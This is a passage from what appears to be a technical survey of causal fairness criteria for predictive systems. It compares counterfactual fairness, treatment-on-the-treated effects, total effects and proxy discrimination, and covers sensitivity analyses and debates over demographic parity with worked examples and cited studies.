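- *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) has race influence prior offences and the charge, but does not interpret its results as an identified causal effect of race.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) assumes that race can affect criminal history and that age and sex are the only sources of confounding. It estimates the spurious effect at −0.026, about 85% of which comes from age. This figure compares outcomes for white defendants with the outcomes expected if everyone were white. Converting it to the formula above requires reversing the sign and dividing by the share of non-white defendants. That share is more than half in these data, so the result is at most about 0.05, compared with about 0.25 in the 2025 audit. The comparison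 is rough because the studies define race and risk differently.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* searched for graphs in which race, age and sex can affect criminal history but not the reverse. It trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race. Changing white defendants' race to African-American and recomputing the other features turned between 27% and 42% of "will not reoffend" predictions into "will reoffend", depending on the classifier. These predictions are not COMPAS scores, and the method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, whereas the 2025 audit attributes everything to them. The paper also tested forbidding the arrow from the protected attribute to one feature in a simulated dataset. For one classifier, this reduced the share of refusals that became acceptances from 60% to 0.3%, and the uncertainty shrank.

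The choice of confounders can reverse a conclusion in the same way. Berarducci and colleagues analysed the income gap between men and women in the Adult data twice. Most of the 19-point gap was causal when education was treated as a confounder and working hours as a mediator. In the later analysis, 97% of a 17-point gap was spurious when family relationship and native country were treated as confounders, and hours and occupation as mediators. The later analysis is doubtful because the relationship field includes "husband" and "wife", which depend on sex.

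Rho and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the graph. Their method can combine several graphs, but they used only one for each attribute. They also argue that the spurious effect of race should count as unfair when the outcome is a score, because software can infer something like a postcode and use it against African-American defendants. This objection to the score is reasonable, but it goes beyond what counterfactual fairness requires.

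### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds that allow unlimited hidden confounding are often too wide to be useful, and assuming none is often implausible. In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor sets an intermediate limit on hidden confounding, calculates the effects possible under it, and then varies the limit.

At the bank, for example, religion has no effect only if other causes account for the whole 17-point gap between the groups. The auditor can ask experts whether that is plausible.

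In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to the law school data. They start with a working model in which GPA and LSAT have independent additive errors, and train a predictor on those errors. They then fit a rival model in which the errors have a correlation p, and use it to generate each student's counterfactual record. They measure unfairness as the average squared difference between the predictions for the actual and counterfactual records. With more than two features, they search for the correlations within the limit that produce the most unfairness.

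An auditor can also choose an unacceptable level of unfairness and find the smallest correlation that would produce it. On both the law school data and a 2014 survey of staff in the British National Health Service, the fair predictor had lower measured unfairness than ordinary predictors at every correlation tested. However, the ordinary predictors' unfairness was measured as their distance from the fair predictor, not from their own counterfactual predictions, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

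Correlated errors may also be less of a threat than this test suggests. Write GPA = g(A) + ε_G and LSAT = f(A, GPA) + ε_L, with race independent of both errors. A sufficiently flexible regression of LSAT on race and GPA leaves the residual

ε_L − E[ε_L | ε_G].

This estimate of ε_L is wrong, but it depends only on the two errors, which do not change with race. A predictor that uses ε_G and this residual is therefore counterfactually fair whatever the correlation. The measured unfairness probably comes from imperfectly fitted equations. The authors suspect the same cause for the sharp rise at small correlations.

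Hidden causes of the protected attribute itself are a more serious problem, because race or religion is then no longer independent of the errors. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for them with a parameter Γ, which limits how much a hidden factor can change the odds that a person has the attribute. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding, and at Γ = 2 the factor can at most double or halve the odds. The paper derives bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects for each Γ. These effects are averages over groups, so the method does not test counterfactual fairness for an individual record.

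They also train a robust predictor to be accurate while keeping the worst case within a chosen limit. In one simulated dataset, the bounds on the indirect effect were −0.25 to −0.14 for an ordinary predictor and −0.02 to −0.01 for the robust one. On data about American prisoners convicted of drug offences, the ordinary predictor gave much longer sentences for non-white people, while the robust predictor gave similar sentences for both groups. The guarantee holds only if the true confounding is within the limit that Γ sets.

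### Reading a bound that contains zero

A bound that includes zero does not show that a predictor is fair. For the non-members who passed their interviews, changing their religion would change the pass rate by between −0.6 and 0. The records are consistent with religion having no effect on these people, but also with it deciding the result for 60% of them.

Counterfactual fairness must hold for every record, so a single bound that excludes zero is enough to show a violation, as it was for the non-members who failed. Showing that a predictor is fair takes narrow bounds around zero for every record. Three of the Adult profiles in *PC-Fairness* illustrate the difference:

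| Bounds on the effect | Exactly fair? | Fair within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.036 to 0.098 | Undetermined | Yes |
| 0.001 to 0.159 | No | Undetermined |
| −0.131 to 0.109 | Undetermined | Undetermined |

A larger sample narrows a bound only if some of its width comes from random error. The range of 0.4 to 1 in the interview example already assumes exact pass rates, so a larger sample would not narrow it. New kinds of information, such as which interviewer each applicant met, could narrow it.

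## How the criteria are related and what each needs

If a predictor is counterfactually fair, its effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) is zero in every group, and so is its total effect. But a predictor can meet both of these conditions without being counterfactually fair. The criterion of no proxy discrimination neither implies the other three criteria nor follows from them.

### From single records to whole groups

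Counterfactual fairness requires that, for every record x, attribute a and alternative a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | x, a).

Multiply both sides by P(x | a), the share of people in group a who have record x, and add up over all records. This averages out the features and leaves

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | a).

The ETT for group a is the difference between these two sides, so it is zero. The same steps work for every group and every alternative value.

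A second round of averaging, this time over groups, gives the total effect. For any value a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y) = Σ_{a*} P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | a*) P(a*).

If the ETT is zero in every group, each group a* would get the same distribution of predictions under any value of the attribute as it gets now. Replacing a with a′ then leaves every term of the sum unchanged, so the total effect is zero.

The proof requires no assumptions about the graph, the equations or hidden causes, so an auditor can infer from a nonzero total effect that the ETT is nonzero in some group, and from a nonzero ETT that some record violates counterfactual fairness. The auditor can also average the effect within a subgroup defined by some of the features, such as minority applicants under 30. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, the protected attribute has no effect on its predictions in any such subgroup, so a nonzero effect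 in one subgroup rules out counterfactual fairness.

When no variable counts as resolving, the test for unresolved discrimination by Kilbertus and colleagues is stricter than counterfactual fairness, because it forbids every directed path from the attribute to the prediction. A predictor that passes is a function of non-descendants of the attribute, so it is counterfactually fair. The converse is false, because the insurer's predictor X − A has two directed paths from A and is counterfactually fair only because they cancel.

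A zero ETT does not imply counterfactual fairness. In the second interview model, changing any applicant's religion would change their result, but each group's pass rate would be half under either religion, so the ETT is zero. A zero total effect does not imply a zero ETT either. In the teacher example, if 5.2% of schools were in rich neighbourhoods, the total effect of a weak class on the firing rate would be zero. But a weak class would lower the rate by 0.74 percentage points among the teachers who have one, nearly all of whom would work in poor neighbourhoods, and raise it by 2.46 points among teachers who have strong classes. These effects cancel because about 77% of teachers would have weak classes.

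### Why the proxy criterion stands apart

Recall the bank that predicts risk from a name, P, and an outside agency's rating, X:

P ← A + N_P

X ← 2A + 0.5P + N_X

Substituting the equation for P into the equation for X gives X = 2.5A + 0.5N_P + N_X. The same substitution shows how each possible predictor responds to religion and to an intervention on the name:

| Predictor | Written with A and the latent variables | Change per unit of A | Change per unit of P, set from outside |
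|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.5A + 0.5N_P + N_X | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| X − 0.5P | 2A + N_X | 2 | 0 |
| X − 1.5P | A − N_P + N_X | 1 | −1 |
| X − 2.5P | −2N_P + N_X | 0 | −2 |
| X − 0.5P − 2A | N_X | 0 | 0 |

The predictor X − 2.5P depends only on latent variables, so it is counterfactually fair. But it fails the proxy test, because setting the name to p makes the prediction 2A − 2p + N_X, which falls by 2 for each unit of p. The predictor X − 0.5P passes the proxy test but is not counterfactually fair, because it rises by 2 for each unit of A.

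X − 2.5P fails the proxy test because it uses the name as a substitute for religion. It subtracts 2.5 points per unit of P to remove everything that religion adds to the rating, but names also vary for other reasons. For example, two members of the minority may both have N_X = 0 but different names. One has a name of average typicality for the group (P = 1), a rating of 2.5 and a prediction of 0. The other has a more typical name (P = 2), a rating of 3 and a prediction of −2, so the bank considers this applicant a lower risk purely because of the name. Counterfactual fairness permits this because religion did not cause the difference between the names, and each applicant would have got the same prediction if they had belonged to the majority.

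A bank can satisfy both counterfactual fairness and no proxy discrimination with the predictor X − 0.5P − 2A, which equals N_X, but only if it uses religion (A) as an input. Without religion, a linear predictor λ_P P + λ_X X satisfies counterfactual fairness only if λ_P = −2.5λ_X, and no proxy discrimination only if λ_P = −0.5λ_X. Both conditions hold only when λ_P = λ_X = 0, which gives everyone the same prediction.

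Satisfying no proxy discrimination would imply a zero total effect if religion influenced ratings only through names and nothing else affected both. The term 2A violates that condition here.

The other three criteria coincide in this model. Its equations are additive, so a change of religion moves every applicant's prediction by the same amount. Individual effects therefore can't have opposite signs and cancel out, and the average effect is zero only if every individual effect is zero.

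### When the total effect equals the parity gap

If nothing confounds the attribute with the prediction, observing the attribute gives the same distribution of predictions as setting it:

P(y | do(a)) = P(y | a).

Makhlouf and colleagues note that this holds whatever mediators lie between the attribute and the prediction. The total effect and the ETT then both equal the observed gap between the groups, and a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy demographic parity.

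Bhadane and colleagues prove this last implication for the Berkeley admissions and note that, without confounding, a valid test of parity also tests counterfactual fairness. In the six largest departments, the 14-point gap between men's and women's admission rates is about ten times its standard error. So if nothing confounded sex with admission, the admissions process was not counterfactually fair, though applicants' choice of department may be the reason.

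When there is confounding, a system can satisfy parity but fail the causal criteria, or the reverse. The teacher-firing system satisfies parity despite having a total effect, and a bank that removed the effect of religion would still fail parity because of the gap due to region.

### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. To show that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, they average over records as above and assume that the latent variables are independent of the protected attribute. They defend this assumption by observing that no arrow leads into the attribute in any causal model they know of.

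Silva accepts this half of the argument for that special case and says that researchers have known of the link since the original paper. This half of the argument does not extend to predictors that use variables associated with the attribute through a common cause, or to path-specific versions of the criterion.

The dispute is about the other half, the claim that a trivial modification makes any predictor with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter start with a predictor whose outputs have the same distribution in every group. They define each person's output as that person's latent variable, u, and construct a new predictor that outputs u. The new predictor makes the same predictions as the old one, but it is counterfactually fair because a latent variable stays the same when the attribute changes.

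An attribute can still affect an output that is called a latent variable. In the second interview model, this construction would treat the interview result as a latent variable, and the process would count as fair even though a change of religion would reverse every result. The theorem therefore shows only that the predictor is fair under some causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge earlier work showing that parity is not enough when the causal model is given, and say that in their setting they can "build a causal model of our choice". An auditor cannot choose the model freely, because the question is how the attribute affects real applicants.

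Silva uses the freedom to choose a causal model to argue against the claim. For any predictor that satisfies parity, an adversary can choose a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor unfair. Silva regards the proof as reification, which here means mistaking a mathematical construct for a real cause.

Silva allows that strong causal assumptions can make parity sufficient for counterfactual fairness. Suppose X = A + ε, where each person's error ε is the same for every value of A. A linear predictor λ₁A + λ₂X then equals (λ₁ + λ₂)A + λ₂ε. It is independent of A only if λ₁ = −λ₂, which leaves a multiple of ε and makes the predictor counterfactually fair. This result depends on the untestable assumption of a shared error, although it is attributed to parity in the theorem.

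Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six predictors on the law school data, with students grouped by race and sex. Two of the predictors rescale ordinary predictions so that the groups match. One replaces a student's rank within their own group with the prediction at that rank in the whole population, and the other does the same on the assumption that predictions follow a bell curve. The last column gives the probability of group differences at least as large as those observed if the groups really had the same distribution:

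| Predictor | Test error | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.881 | below 10⁻¹⁷⁸ |
| Race and sex omitted | 0.933 | about 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Latent knowledge | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Additive errors | 0.908 | about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Rescaled with a bell curve | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Rescaled by rank | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The rescaled predictions satisfy parity and are more accurate than those based on latent knowledge. A developer who wants parity therefore has a good reason to use rescaling, but these results do not show that rescaling is counterfactually fair.

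The estimated additive errors clearly differ between groups, so the causal model seems to fail the only part of its additive assumption that data can test. This result calls for some caution because Silva could not follow how Rosenblatt and Witter implemented the predictor that uses these errors. Silva also objects that they present omitting race and sex as the original Level 1 method, which actually uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute.

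Rosenblatt and Witter favour rescaling partly because it preserves the order of people within each group, whereas the counterfactually fair predictors reorder people a lot. Silva finds the reordering unsurprising, since first-year grades are hard to predict and even an ordinary regression ranks students very differently from how their actual grades rank them. Silva also sees no clear reason to preserve the order that an unfair predictor produces.

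### What each criterion needs

| Criterion | Question asked | Causal knowledge needed | When identifiable | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Given everything on record, would this person's prediction have been the same with another attribute? | A full causal model, or only a list of non-descendants if the predictor uses nothing else | Generally not if the predictor uses mediators; always if it uses only non-descendants | Group gaps due to common causes; opposite effects on people with identical records |
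| ETT | Would one group's predictions change if its members had another attribute? | A causal graph | Always in Markovian models; sometimes in others | Opposite effects within the group |
| Total effect | Would predictions change if everyone's attribute changed? | A causal graph | Always in Markovian models; sometimes in others | Opposite effects within or between groups |
| No proxy discrimination | Would predictions change if the proxy changed? | A choice of proxies, and a graph of the variables around them | Always in Markovian models; sometimes in others | Influences that bypass the proxy; opposite effects of the proxy |

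Computing these effects from records also requires overlap.

Makhlouf and colleagues rank fairness criteria by applicability, using Pearl's three levels of causation. Demographic parity belongs to the first level, observation, and anyone with records can compute it. Total effect and no proxy discrimination belong to the second, intervention. An auditor can apply them if an experiment is possible or if the effects can be identified from the causal graph and records. The effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) and counterfactual fairness both belong to the third level, counterfactuals. The survey ranks ETT as more applicable because it conditions only on the sensitive attribute, whereas counterfactual fairness also conditions on any mediators in the record.

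The survey treats criteria that condition on the true outcome as a special case. One of them, individual equalized counterfactual odds, is counterfactual fairness with the added requirement that the actual and counterfactual person have the same outcome. The outcome is a common effect of several variables. Conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent, so even a Markovian model then behaves as if it had hidden confounding.

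The ranking is a rough guide. If the attribute has two values, the ETT is identifiable whenever the total effect is, even though the ETT ranks one level higher. The position of counterfactual fairness depends on the predictor. A developer who uses only non-descendants of the attribute can establish counterfactual fairness from the causal order alone. By the proof above, the ETT and total effect are then both zero, even if unrecorded confounders would make them impossible to estimate for other predictors.

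Makhlouf and colleagues consider demographic parity sufficient if there is no confounding and no mediator whose influence counts as legitimate. They recommend individual criteria when a decision-maker may be hiding deliberate discrimination, because group averages are easier to manipulate, and when people may face discrimination for a combination of attributes. Among these criteria, they suggest counterfactual fairness if the latent variables are known. An auditor may struggle to meet that condition when a company is hiding its biases, because the company is unlikely to disclose the latent variables.

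### When only part of the graph is known

Data alone often can't determine the direction of a causal arrow. Suppose that 40% of a religious minority and 80% of the majority have steady jobs, and that a bank lends to everyone who has one. These data are consistent with religion affecting employment or employment affecting religion. Without confounding, belonging to the minority lowers the approval rate by 40 percentage points if religion affects employment, and has no effect if employment affects religion. Background knowledge can settle the direction here, because few people change their religion when they find a job.

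In larger datasets, causal discovery algorithms can infer the direction of some arrows from patterns of independence and leave the rest undirected. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) show when such a graph is enough in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*. They use a criterion from Salimi and colleagues that lets a developer name variables through which the attribute may legitimately act. In their main experiments they name none, which reduces it to the total-effect criterion.

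They prove that the total effect is identifiable exactly when no undirected edge touches the protected attribute. Undirected edges elsewhere do no harm. If religion affects both employment, m, and savings, s, and nothing confounds religion with either, then

P(ŷ | do(a)) = Σ_{m,s} P(ŷ | a, m, s) P(m, s | a).

This uses the joint distribution of employment and savings in each religious group, which is the same whichever of the two affects the other.

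The condition that no undirected edge touches the attribute also helps with the other criteria. The attribute's parents are then known, so the back-door formula also gives the ETT. Zuo and colleagues note that the graph then shows whether each feature is a descendant of the attribute. A developer can therefore still build a counterfactually fair predictor from non-descendants. For no proxy discrimination, the corresponding requirement is that no undirected edge touches the proxy. But the method does not extend to counterfactual fairness for predictors that use descendants, because identifying counterfactuals in such graphs remains an open problem.

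Zuo and colleagues estimate how the features are distributed under each value of the attribute and simulate records from those distributions. They then train a neural network to minimise prediction error plus λ times the distance between its predictions for the simulated groups, so a larger λ puts more weight on fairness.

They tested the method on random linear models with between 5 and 30 variables. Predictors that used only definite non-descendants had almost no unfairness but much larger errors than unrestricted ones. With some values of λ, the new method was nearly as fair as the restricted predictors and nearly as accurate as the unrestricted ones. On the maths grades of 395 students, with sex as the protected attribute, the trade-off was similar, though the test relied on only 19 simulated records for female students and 20 for male students. In a dataset of 32,581 borrowers, age had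 no non-descendants, so the restricted predictor had no inputs. The new method could still trade accuracy for a smaller difference between predictions at ages 23 and 30.

Part of this gain in accuracy may come from the weaker criterion. The penalty depends only on the overall distributions of predictions, so the network can reduce it by balancing opposite effects on different people.

If an undirected edge touches the attribute, Zuo and colleagues list the possible directions, compute the unfairness in each resulting graph and penalise the average. In the employment example, the unfairness is 40 points in one graph and 0 in the other, so the average of 20 is wrong in both. Russell and colleagues rejected averaging over competing causal models for a similar reason. Penalising the unfairness in the worst graph would be more cautious.

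The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the way people entered the dataset does not distort it. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. The sampler by Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim allows hidden common causes, and the bounds by Rossetto and Antonucci need only the order of the causes, but both methods give a range instead of a single value. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* audits individual decisions without a fully specified graph, but it also assumes there are no hidden common causes.
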